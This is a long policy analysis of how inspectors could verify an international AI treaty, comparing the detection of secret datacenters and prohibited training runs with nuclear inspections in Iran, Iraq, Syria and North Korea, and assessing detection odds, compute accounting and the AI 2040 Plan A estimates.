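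Krawec proposes AI versions of several IAEA tools. In one, datacenter operators would send a central body confidential lists of their chips, servers and cooling equipment. Krawec thinks this would be hard to introduce soon because no body has the power to demand such lists, and considers a public database of AI news and documents much more feasible. The database would reveal most about companies that publish a lot and less about a secret state project, though it might show that a known researcher had stopped publishing or that a supplier had received an unusual order.

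Information from foreign governments can be the most valuable, but those governments often have a stake in the result. The United States provided some of the information that led to the inspection request in North Korea, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In a letter reproduced by the United Nations, North Korea's atomic energy minister called the dispute "a political issue generated by the United States". The inspectors' best answer to that complaint was the samples they had collected themselves.

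States can also use inspections to gather intelligence. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Since then, any state that accuses inspectors of spying has been able to cite a real case. Companies would have a similar worry under an AI treaty, because a government could pass on a weak tip to try to see inside a competitor's best datacenter. Inspectors could reduce this risk by requiring some independent evidence for a tip, such as a power supply that does not fit the building's stated use.

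### What inspectors could do under an AI treaty

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes undeclared clusters inside known datacenters from standalone ones. In known datacenters, inspectors could use the design checks mentioned earlier to look for hidden rooms. The concealed storey at Yongbyon shows why inspectors would need pictures taken during construction as well as a tour. The state's officials would accompany the inspectors throughout, as in nuclear arms control.

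Daley would let the joint secretariat request access to suspicious buildings elsewhere when evidence suggested a violation. Scher and colleagues at MIRI also want inspections on demand. A treaty could allow each side a fixed number of visits a year, as New START did when it let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 inspections of the other's nuclear forces. A quota limits harassment, but a cheating state would also know how many inspections it had to get through undetected each year.

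*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that if a visit left doubts, the treaty body could ask for explanations, investigate further, demand a temporary pause at some clusters or impose partial penalties. It also suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. That is sensible, but somebody would have to enforce it. The United States and China can both veto Security Council decisions, so reporting either of them to the council, as the IAEA did with North Korea, would achieve little. The other parties would need a response they could carry out themselves, such as resuming the training the treaty had banned.

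### How quickly evidence could disappear

A state could use the notice period to clear a site. The reference cluster's 12,500 servers weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes, or about 80 truckloads. If each server took one person an hour to remove, 500 people would need about two days. With two hours' notice, the state could remove very few of them, but the 108 hours in the Chemical Weapons Convention could be enough to empty the building unless inspectors were already watching the exits. The state could delete digital records within minutes, so a treaty body could rely on them only if it had secure copies.

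An enrichment plant of Fordow's size would probably take longer to dismantle, because its 3,000 centrifuges are connected by pipes that contain uranium gas. It would also leave more lasting evidence. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop for months and renovated the building, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. At al-Kibar, uranium particles survived the bombing, the demolition and the burial of the ruins.

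A cleared datacenter would leave no equivalent of those particles. Its very large substation and cooling plant would take much longer to remove than the chips, and satellites would probably have photographed them. Inspectors who arrived late could therefore show that the building had been suitable for a large cluster, but they might not be able to prove that the chips had ever been there. An AI treaty should set notice periods in hours and let inspectors watch the exits as soon as they ask for access.

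### Secrets that a visit can reveal

Honest states also have reasons to refuse inspectors. In a 2020 article on why arms control is so rare, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that the access a state needs to check an agreement may also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a war. Some agreements that both sides would like are impossible because any access sufficient to check compliance would reveal so much that the inspected state would be safer without the agreement.

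*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cites Saddam Hussein's obstruction of UN inspectors. He feared that they would learn about the security system that protected him and that foreign powers would use the knowledge against him. American analysts later took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Under an AI treaty, armed forces might likewise want to keep the location of their chips secret, and companies would want to protect their models and training methods.

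Managed access is the usual response when a state objects that an inspection would expose sensitive information. Under the Additional Protocol, the state can ask for arrangements that protect this information, as long as inspectors can still establish that there is no undeclared nuclear activity. The hosts may cover equipment, switch off screens or let inspectors choose a sample of rooms. Suppose a building has 40 rooms and four contain undeclared chips. Inspectors who pick ten rooms at random have a 70% chance of entering at least one of the four, while the other 30 rooms stay closed. Sampling works only if the hosts cannot move the chips after the inspectors have chosen.

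Managed access also makes a refusal stronger evidence of a hidden site, because an honest state has less reason to refuse. In the earlier example for China, analysts had 36 suspicious industrial sites, one of which was the secret cluster. If the state would refuse 90% of visits to the cluster and 30% of visits to innocent sites, to protect other secrets, a refusal would raise the chance that a site is the cluster from 3% to only 8%. If managed access cut refusals at innocent sites to 1%, a refusal would raise that chance to 72%.

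The trade-off should be milder for finding a datacenter than for checking what it does, because inspectors can recognise halls full of servers and a 150 MW cooling system without seeing any code. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites where possible, which would leave inspectors fewer military compounds to enter. They also suggest devices that would monitor military chips without revealing where the chips are. That might reassure generals, but it would make searching harder, because inspectors who found an unknown datacenter could not easily tell whether it was one of the monitored ones.

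### The test-ban dispute of 1963

The argument over three or seven inspections a year shows how this trade-off can block an agreement. Washington wanted visits to help tell underground tests from earthquakes, while Moscow feared spying. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. They settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from a distance. Daley points out that they left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive checks.

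The chance that a quota of inspections will find a secret cluster depends on how many suspicious sites there are. With 36 sites and no reason to prefer one over another, three visits a year would give inspectors an 8% chance of reaching the cluster, seven would give 19%, and even New START's 18 would give only 50%. A good tip would improve these odds far more than a few extra visits.

Daley warns that better technology may not end such disputes. AI that helps inspectors learn more from each visit also helps them infer more secrets, which gives the host more reason to restrict access. Restrictions leave doubts, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand still more intrusive checks. This is a serious problem for monitoring the work done in declared datacenters, but less so for finding hidden ones, because there inspectors mainly need to find out whether a supposed warehouse is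 full of servers.

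## Why finding a datacenter does not prove prohibited training

Inspectors who find a datacenter still have to establish what its servers were used for. At a nuclear site, they can often do this by testing dust for traces of uranium, which last for years. A training run leaves only computer files, which are easy to delete, and the memories of staff.

### What uranium leaves behind

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which analyses samples for the IAEA, says every process that handles nuclear material releases a little of it, however tightly operators seal the equipment. Inspectors collect these traces by wiping surfaces with cotton squares 10 cm across, and the IAEA can detect less than a trillionth of a gram.

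A mass spectrometer can measure the proportion of uranium-235 in a single particle of uranium by knocking atoms out of it and sorting them by mass with a magnet. A trillionth of a gram of uranium contains about 2.5 billion atoms, of which about 18 million are uranium-235 in natural uranium and well over 2 billion in weapons-grade uranium. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a particle shows the same level of enrichment decades later. According to the IAEA, inspectors' samples from Iraq contained extremely depleted uranium that only electromagnetic separation could have produced.

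The Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran shows how such evidence can overcome a denial. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* describes it as a small complex that had passed for a watch factory. In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that the workshop had made centrifuge parts, but said that nobody had tested them with uranium. When inspectors visited in March, officials kept them out of one building, saying it was a store and they had no keys. Iran allowed sampling in August, after it had altered the premises considerably. It said it was turning the store into a laboratory, and the IAEA warned that the changes might affect the results.

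The August samples nonetheless contained particles of both low and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. Two other findings also suggested undeclared work with uranium. In March, inspectors had found 1.9 kg of uranium gas missing from two cylinders, and Iran blamed the loss on leaking valves and summer heat. According to the IAEA's August 2003 report, the agency's centrifuge experts also judged that Iran could not have reached the level of technology at Natanz without testing centrifuges with uranium gas.

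In October 2003 Iranian officials told inspectors that the centrifuges from the Kalaye workshop had been scrapped. Later that month Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges there between 1999 and 2002, and said it had reached an enrichment of 1.2%. At the end of the month it presented the centrifuges to inspectors. Iran had no detailed technical reports on the tests, but the man who had led the research supplied his personal notebooks, according to the IAEA's November 2003 report.

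The admission did not explain the highly enriched particles, which inspectors had also found at Natanz before Iran put any uranium into the plant. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts. If that was false, Iran had either made or imported highly enriched uranium in secret. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation* reports that the IAEA compared parts with different histories and took samples in Pakistan, where the parts were thought to have originated. By September 2005, the IAEA had concluded that the evidence tended to support Iran's account for most of the highly enriched particles, but the low-enriched ones still needed explaining (Arms Control Wonk, 2005).

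A uranium particle shows how far somebody enriched the uranium, but not necessarily where. Inspectors needed two years and another country's help to settle most of that question, but they could at least keep testing the same physical evidence as new explanations emerged.

### What computing leaves behind

A chip multiplies and adds numbers whether it is training a model, running one, or forecasting the weather. Scher and Thiergart identify this as the basic difficulty in telling large training runs from other AI work. The chip's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Wear on the chip may show that it was used heavily, but not which computations it ran.

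An operator can also quickly send the most important product of a training run, the model's weights, out of the datacenter. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second could transfer in under three minutes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns of a "large leap" from locating a datacenter to determining how it is used.

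Investigators could still look for some evidence of prohibited training, but most of it is available only while the site is running or until somebody deletes it.

| Evidence | What would suggest training | Another possible explanation | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and wiring | AI chips with very fast connections across the whole site | Running very large models, or scientific simulations | Until somebody removes the equipment |
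| Power use | Thousands of chips speeding up and slowing down together for weeks | A large simulation | Only if somebody recorded it |
| Network traffic | Heavy traffic between servers but little to outside users | Internal or classified work | Only if somebody recorded it |
| Stored files | A series of saved versions of one model | Copies from a run at another site | Until somebody deletes them |
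| Logs | Records of a training job | False or incomplete records | Until somebody deletes every copy |
| Staff | An engineer's account of the run | A mistake or a lie | Years |

Chips and wiring are good evidence of what a site could do. Poor wiring is stronger evidence against large-scale training than good wiring is for it. The type of chip is less informative because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, buyers could probably adapt some chips designed for inference to training without much effort.

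**Power use** can suggest that a site is training a model, because the chips in a conventional training run work in step and many pause together. Meta reported that such pauses could change its power demand by tens of megawatts almost instantly while it trained Llama 3. A site that answers users' questions has a less regular load that tends to follow the working day. Investigators would need a meter at the site or its substation to see the difference, since a satellite that passes over occasionally cannot record second-to-second changes.

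Scher and Thiergart doubt that such patterns would be reliable against a determined state, which could accept a 20% slower training run to make it look like inference. They suggest that inspectors could first examine the code for an approved job and record the power it draws, then check that later readings match. This would help at a declared site, but inspectors would have no baseline at a secret one.

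Network traffic can show whether a site has customers. If each chip in the reference cluster produced 1,000 tokens a second, the text alone would total roughly 3 gigabits per second. Commercial services send far more, because each token is usually sent separately with about 200 bytes of added data. A site that drew 150 MW for weeks and sent out almost no data would clearly not be running a public chatbot, but it could still be doing lawful research for its owner.

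**Stored files** would be the strongest technical evidence of training. During training, a developer saves the model at intervals, along with temporary data the software needs to resume after a fault. A model that is only answering questions does not need this data. Training usually takes 16 bytes per weight, so a full save of a trillion-weight model would be about 16 terabytes, eight times the size of the finished model. Inspectors who found a series of these saves could be fairly confident that somebody had trained the model, though perhaps somewhere else. A finished model alone would be much weaker evidence, because the owner could have downloaded it.

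**Logs** are only as trustworthy as whoever keeps them. They are more useful when an outsider also has a copy, as when foreign banks held records of payments for Iraq's weapons programmes. **Staff testimony** is the evidence most likely to survive a clean-up, and the people who ran the job know what it was for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates the effectiveness of interviews as unclear, because it depends on how well those involved can lie. At Kalaye, the inspectors could compare what the researchers said with the particles and the missing gas. At an emptied datacenter, they might have only the size of its power supply, which would be consistent with many different accounts.

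### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

Training was easier to distinguish from inference when developers spent nearly all their computing on teaching a model to predict text. They now also use reinforcement learning extensively. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, such as mathematical problems, and a program scores the results. The developer then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the chips' time.

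Producing a token takes about 2 operations per weight and learning from it takes about 6, but chips usually run much less efficiently when producing text. If they reach 10% of their rated speed during production and 40% during learning, and the model learns from every token, production takes about 57% of the total time. If the developer keeps only a quarter of the tokens for learning, production takes about 84%.

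One site could produce a model's attempts at tasks while another site adjusts the model's weights. The first site would look much like an ordinary inference site. One clue would be that it repeatedly receives updated weights, which are far larger than users' questions.

A treaty would have to specify whether this work counts towards its limit on training. If it does not, states could do much of their development outside the limit. If it does, inspectors would need to know why a model produced each batch of text, because the same text could be used by a customer or in a training run. Scher and Thiergart studied limits on the first stage of training partly because those limits are simpler to define. They expect the size of that stage to become a poor measure of danger, and think states may eventually have to regulate the later stages and inference as well.

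### How a declared site could prove its use

At a declared site, the owner and the inspectors can prepare before any work begins. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a system that records every job but lets inspectors check only samples. Devices on the network cables copy the data entering and leaving the servers. The owner keeps the data, and the inspectors receive only a hash, a short code that does not reveal the data but would change if anyone altered it.

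Later, the inspectors choose some records at random. The owner has to put the original data into a secure facility, where computers confirm that it matches the hash and repeat the calculation. The inspectors learn only whether the owner described the job accurately. If 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, so most of the computing would never need repeating.

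These checks cover recorded jobs, so the inspectors also have to rule out unrecorded ones. They can do this by accounting for the chips' time:

unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours available − chip-hours of verified work

The reference cluster provides 240 million chip-hours over 100 days. If inspectors verify 95% of them, the remaining 12 million are equivalent to 5,000 chips running for the full 100 days, enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 35 times the limit of 10²⁴ in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. To rule out a run above that limit, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.8% of the chip-hours. If the limit were 10²⁶, they could leave 14% unexplained.

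Accounting for chip-hours precisely would be difficult. Chips wait for data, break down and repeat calculations to save memory, so an accurate record can show much less computation than the hardware could have done. Some datacenters also do work unrelated to AI, which needs its own checks. This accounting is therefore much better suited to a treaty that bans only very large runs.

The equipment is also unfinished. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order". Cankaya tries to avoid needing one by having each side rely on devices it made itself, and wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, states will probably be able to get around most of the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress on them.

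*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler device for the cables between a datacenter and the outside world. The device should make it very hard to send out a secretly trained model unnoticed, though it would not prevent the training itself. Guards would also have to make sure nobody carried the model out on a drive.

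None of this helps at a site that inspectors discover afterwards, because the hashes have to exist before anyone has a reason to lie. The owner of a secret cluster could hand over records of harmless work, and the inspectors could repeat that work successfully. This would prove that the work was possible, but not that those chips had done it on those dates. Cankaya and Kryś's team say their design does not cover undeclared computing.

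Inspectors have a better chance of proving prohibited training at a site that is still running. If they got in quickly, they could keep anyone from touching the machines, copy the contents of memory and storage, and question the people on duty. But this depends on surprise, and the treaties described earlier give a state hours or days of notice.

### Why civil and military uses are hard to separate

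AI chips are an extreme case of a common problem in arms control, which is that military technologies often have civilian uses too. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Almost all had civilian uses, but states still managed to limit some of them. The paper explains why some were limited and others weren't by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

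The first question determines how closely inspectors have to look, and the second determines how many unrelated secrets they might learn. Combining the answers gives four groups.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few technical obstacles to a treaty | Warships and aircraft: treaties possible with limited inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: treaties possible with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no treaties |

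Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone". A spacecraft that clears debris with a net, for example, looks much like one that attacks satellites, and inspectors who examined them closely enough to tell them apart could learn about much else in orbit. Nuclear technology is also hard to judge from outside, as American doubts about al-Kibar's purpose showed. But few industries use it, so governments could open their nuclear plants to inspectors without exposing the rest of the economy.

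AI computing seems to belong in the dead zone. The same chips serve armies, banks and hospitals, and a close inspection could expose the secrets of all of them. This is a serious argument against a treaty that depends on knowing what every chip is doing. It is not conclusive, because Vaynman and Volpe looked only at the effect of technology, and politics can make states accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

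States can also make different uses of the same technology easier to tell apart. In the 1970s, American and Soviet civilian rockets stood on open launch pads, while military missiles built with much the same technology sat in underground silos. The connection limits that Scher and Thiergart suggest could have a similar effect, because a site wired for large-scale training would then stand out, at least to someone who could get inside.

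### Making an undeclared cluster a violation

A simpler legal remedy is to require states to declare every cluster above a certain size and to treat any failure to do so as a violation, whatever the cluster is used for. Inspectors would then have to show only that an undeclared cluster above the limit existed, and would not need to distinguish training from weather forecasting.

The IAEA's handling of Kalaye is a useful precedent because the agency could report a breach without first settling Iran's intentions. It found that the equipment there was suitable for small-scale enrichment, so Iran should have declared the workshop. The agency reported that failure as a breach while saying there was no evidence so far that Iran's undeclared activities were part of a weapons programme.

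A rule that covered only chips would still fail if the state removed them before inspectors arrived. The duty to declare should also cover buildings equipped to power and cool a cluster above the limit. The buildings would probably still be there, and a state that had declared one as a smelter would have to show inspectors the smelting equipment.

**Honest mistakes.** The number of accidental violations would depend heavily on the cluster size limit. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for at most 200 clusters of 10,000. If owners overlooked 1% of those clusters, the treaty body would have two cases to investigate. With a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, there could be as many as 125,000 clusters and 1,250 omissions. A government could plausibly overlook a university's server room, but not a cluster that cost billions of dollars. The treaty body could reasonably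 let owners correct small omissions without penalty if they opened the site promptly, and treat very large ones as deliberate unless the state could show otherwise.

Cankaya describes a similar problem with technical monitoring. A record may fail a check because of cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray. The treaty will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, but cheating becomes safer if they accept every excuse. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough investigations, and cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

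Armed forces would probably ask for an exemption. If it were broad, any state caught with a secret cluster could avoid the rule by saying that the cluster belonged to the army. Nuclear safeguards offer a narrower model. Under the standard agreement, a state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel, but it has to make arrangements with the IAEA first and report the total amount. An AI treaty could likewise allow each state a fixed number of military chips, declared in advance. Inspectors could then reject a claim of military use made only after they had found the site, but they would still have trouble checking that a declared military cluster was within its quota.

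Proposals differ widely on how large a cluster must be before a state has to declare it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts at 16 H100s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is concerned with thousands of advanced chips, and suggests that a limit in the hundreds of thousands might be more practical. Under that limit, a state would not have to declare the reference cluster. A low limit would catch dispersed training but would require inspectors to supervise many small businesses and laboratories. The parties would also have to agree on which chips count, and on whether several buildings under one owner form one cluster.

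These disputes would be easier to settle before anyone had been accused. A limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents that counted chips' memory as well as their speed would clearly cover the reference cluster, and most of the sites that could replace it if it were split into a few large ones. It would not cover thousands of tiny sites, so a treaty would still need chip tracking for those.

**The response.** A rule that is easy to prove may also seem easy to forgive. Cankaya uses a standard condition from computer security, under which a party that wants to stay hidden will not cheat if

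chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

Making undeclared clusters illegal gives inspectors a better chance of proving a violation, but the other parties decide the penalty. If a state says that its secret cluster only ran weather models, and the other parties treat the violation as a minor paperwork error, the rule will deter very little. The parties could prevent this by agreeing beforehand that any undeclared cluster above the limit must shut down while inspectors count its chips, and that larger clusters will bring heavier penalties.

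## Estimates of how likely a secret AI project is to be caught

Nobody has measured how likely other states would be to catch a secret AI project. Researchers can start from the record of secret nuclear programmes, which includes few cases, or build an estimate from assumptions about chips, satellites and informants. Both approaches suggest that other states would probably find a large secret project eventually, but it is much less certain that they would find it in time.

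### How long nuclear programmes stayed hidden

The table shows roughly how long each of eight secret programmes ran before foreign governments or inspectors worked out what it was. Some of the dates are ranges because states seldom disclose when they started a programme or when their intelligence agencies discovered another state's.

| Programme | Hidden work began | Outsiders identified it | Delay in years |
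|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Dimona reactor | 1958 | 1960 | 2–3 |
| South Africa, nuclear explosives | 1974 | 1977 | 3 |
| Pakistan, centrifuges | 1974–76 | 1978 | 2–4 |
| North Korea, enrichment | Late 1990s | 2002 | 3–6 |
| Libya, centrifuges | 1995 | 2000–03 | 5–8 |
| Syria, al-Kibar reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 |
| Iraq, calutrons | 1982 | 1991 | 9 |
| Iran, centrifuges | 1985 | 2002 | 17 |

The median delay before detection is about five or six years. Iran's delay was 17 years, but most of that time was spent on small-scale research and purchasing, and Iranian exiles identified the Natanz site within about two years of the start of construction there. Large buildings seem to be discovered faster than workshops, which is mildly encouraging for efforts to find large datacenters.

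Some of these discoveries were partial. According to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*, the CIA's first special estimate on Dimona, dated 8 December 1960, stated as fact that Israel was building a reactor. But the American government did not know that the French-Israeli deal included a plutonium separation plant, and officials who suspected a weapons programme could not prove it.

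The table leaves out any programme that nobody ever found, so it makes detection look more likely and faster than it was. If there was one such programme besides these eight, outsiders caught 89% of the nine. If there were four, outsiders caught only 67% of the twelve. A smaller bias makes detection look slower, because agencies may have known about some programmes for years before they said so, as they did with Fordow.

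A count of discoveries has the same weakness, because the chance of catching any one programme depends on how many were running. Allison and Herzog calculate a worldwide rate of 0.11 discoveries of covert nuclear activity a year between 1991 and 2024, or about one every nine years. If one secret programme was running at a time, its chance of discovery was about 11% a year, but if there were usually three, each had a chance of less than 4%.

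Governments also have to judge how far a programme has got. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount developed into a 2014 journal article, describes how the United States overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others. At the end of the Second World War, American agencies expected a Soviet bomb in 1953, and Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought it would take 20 years (Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*). The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The agencies underestimated Iraq's programme in 1990 and overestimated it in 2002. Because the errors have gone in both directions, a treaty body could not simply correct for them.

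### The AI 2040 estimates

The most detailed public estimate of the size of a secret AI project comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes long scenarios about the future of AI. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. The plan would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040 (Axios' *First look* (2026)). The United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into datacenters the other could audit, make AI research public, and gradually raise the permitted level of AI.

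One estimate covers a Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal, assuming that China carries it out competently and the United States enforces the deal competently. China could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power at the start of the deal (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents (H100e), before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project later. The scenario itself uses a smaller figure, about 500,000 H100e.

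The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029. Using that total, the estimates convert roughly as follows.

| Estimate | H100e | Share of world total | Equivalent in reference clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Used in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 5 |
| Median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 15 |
| High end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 28 |

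An 80% interval normally leaves a 10% chance that the true value is below its low end. The authors' estimate therefore implies about a 90% chance that a competent effort could obtain at least two reference clusters' worth of chips, even under a well-enforced deal.

The shares are small because the authors expect most chips to be easy to trace. Few companies design or make them, most sit in enormous datacenters, and sales records lead to many of the rest. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is close to the high end of the interval. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gives a similar figure, about 99%, for the share of computing power at large sites that states could declare.

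Present-day evidence is less reassuring. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, so they put a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster at around a million chips, or 5% of the total. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 made up about 3% of the world's computing power at that time. Both figures are well above 1.4%, but those chips have many owners and a state would have to gather them.

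If the world's stock grows to 200 million H100e, all the chips smuggled by 2025 would make up only about 0.3% of it. The AI Futures Project's range therefore depends mostly on how well governments track the chips made between now and the start of a deal. The range seems plausible if governments start tracking soon, but optimistic if they wait.

The authors also expect a hidden project to progress slowly. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100e go to AI research and development, roughly 200 times as much computing power as a project with 500,000 H100e would have. Alexander says the authors calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

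In the scenario, both governments are very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists, thanks to lie detectors and methods of checking AI work without revealing its content. Kokotajlo estimates about a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors would work in a world like the scenario's. Even without these technologies, the team thinks a project with 500,000 H100e would very likely be caught, though it is less sure. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they say they remain substantially uncertain.

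### Objections and replies

One reader asked why a covert project would take more than ten years to do what the scenario's open race does in about one. The authors replied that computing power is a main driver of progress and the project would have very little of it.

That reply is reasonable but far from certain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than 8 H100e for about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important help much more at large scale. Scher concludes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing power slows frontier research. If it slows research less than the AI Futures Project assumes, the decade could shrink considerably.

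Other critics worry that if scientists discovered a much more efficient way to train AI, the plan's transparency would immediately reveal it to any hidden project. The authors accept this and say it could not be undone. They want regulators to steer companies away from such discoveries and towards progress that depends on large numbers of chips. Some critics would restrict publication instead. A reply in the discussion pointed out that even then, if American and Chinese officials were present in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the discovery and either could use it in secret.

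Some readers think the concern about covert projects is excessive. One estimated a more than 70% chance that espionage would expose a covert project in a world that took the danger seriously enough to dismantle its chip factories. This reader also believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, so a project that could not replace them would shrink. Another expected the number of hidden chips to fall because staff would reveal them, new leaders would change policy and owners would sell to buy-back programmes.

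Kokotajlo answered that dismantling the factories could make a small hidden project more dangerous. Under Plan A, 100,000 secret chips would give a state little advantage because everyone else would have far more. If the rest of the world had given up advanced chips, the same 100,000 might eventually let the state take the lead. A stricter treaty can therefore need better detection than a looser one.

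A commenter also objected that states usually cheat quietly, at a level too low to provoke retaliation. The commenter quoted the plan's aim of "99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute was verified" and asked for equally precise figures on other ways of cheating, such as hiding messages in monitored data. Even if the plan met its aim for compute, the unverified 0.1% of the scenario's total would be 200,000 H100e, or two reference clusters.

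### Combining several ways of looking

Koopmanschap and Barten note that using several independent methods raises the chance of detection. Suppose that satellites have a 10% chance of exposing a project in any year, chip records also have 10%, and informants have 15%. These numbers are invented. If the three methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85) = 31% in one year

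1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85)³ = 67% over three years

Three weak methods therefore make a fairly strong one, but only if they fail for different reasons. A state with an excellent security service might defeat all three. Suppose half of all secret projects are hidden too well for any of the methods to find, while each method's chance of finding the other half is double that in the first example, at 20%, 20% and 30% a year. Each method's average chance is unchanged, but the combined chance over three years falls from 67% to 46%, and it can never rise above 50%, however long the search goes on.

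There is good reason to distrust long projections from a yearly detection rate. If a search has failed for years, either there is nothing to find or the project is well hidden, and repeating the same methods will help little. A new method that fails for different reasons would add more than a better version of an old one.

Leads from one detection method sometimes make another more effective, as when earlier leads narrowed the satellite search for al-Kibar. Agencies that share tips quickly can therefore have a higher chance of catching a secret project than the one calculated with the formula for independent methods.

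### False alarms

More searching also produces more mistaken suspicions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of the suspicious sites inspectors examine are real violations. Their test raises an alarm at 60% of the real violations and at 5% of the innocent sites. Out of 1,000 sites, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 30 | 20 | 50 |
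| Innocent sites | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| All sites | 77.5 | 922.5 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 77.5 alarms correspond to actual violations, so an alarm means a 39% chance of a violation. That is a strong reason to send inspectors but a poor one to bomb the site. If there is no alarm, the chance of a violation falls from 5% to about 2%, which is reassuring but doesn't rule one out.

A second alarm from an independent test with the same error rates would raise the chance from 39% to 88%. If the second test used the same evidence as the first, its alarm would barely change the chance. The apparent signs of an Iraqi nuclear programme in 2002 were not independent either, because American analysts interpreted them all in light of the same belief.

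False alarms would be especially dangerous under Plan A, because each side could destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal broke down. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, compares this with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know that it can. A dangerous AI project gives no such clear signal, so governments might have to rely on a panel of experts who often disagree. The critic also fears that a government might use an ambiguous alarm as an excuse to attack for other reasons.

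In his general reply to the critique, Kokotajlo said that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present situation and that he would welcome better rules. That does not solve the problem of ambiguous evidence. A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring an inspection first when there is an alarm, and allowing force only if inspectors confirm a violation or the state refuses them entry.

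### Detection in time

Early warning gives other governments more choices. Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* argues that detecting Israel's nuclear programme earlier would have given them more options for stopping it. The National Academies, in a chapter on undeclared nuclear weapons, describe timely warning as the purpose of a monitoring system.

How early inspectors need to catch a secret project depends on how long the project takes. Iraq had worked on enrichment for nine years by 1991 and still had no bomb, so a foreign government that found the programme after five years would have had time for inspections, sanctions and negotiation. A secret AI cluster might take two years to build and 100 days to train a model. If other states found it after five years, the model would be almost three years old, and the state that trained it could have copied it to many places.

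The same detection rate therefore gives very different results for different projects. The table uses the invented combined rate of 31% a year, held constant from the first day of work.

| Project | Duration | Chance of discovery before it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Training run in a cluster that is already built | 100 days | 10% |
| Factory conversion as fast as Colossus 1, then training | 8 months | 22% |
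| New site, then training | 2.3 years | 57% |
| Covert project as slow as AI 2040 expects | 10 years | 98% |

The last row is too optimistic if some projects are much better hidden than others. But much of the disagreement about whether a treaty could work is about which row is closest to reality. If a secret project needs a decade to become dangerous, inspectors can miss it for several years and still catch it in time. If one training run is enough, their best chance to catch it is before the run starts, while the state is still collecting chips and installing power and cooling.
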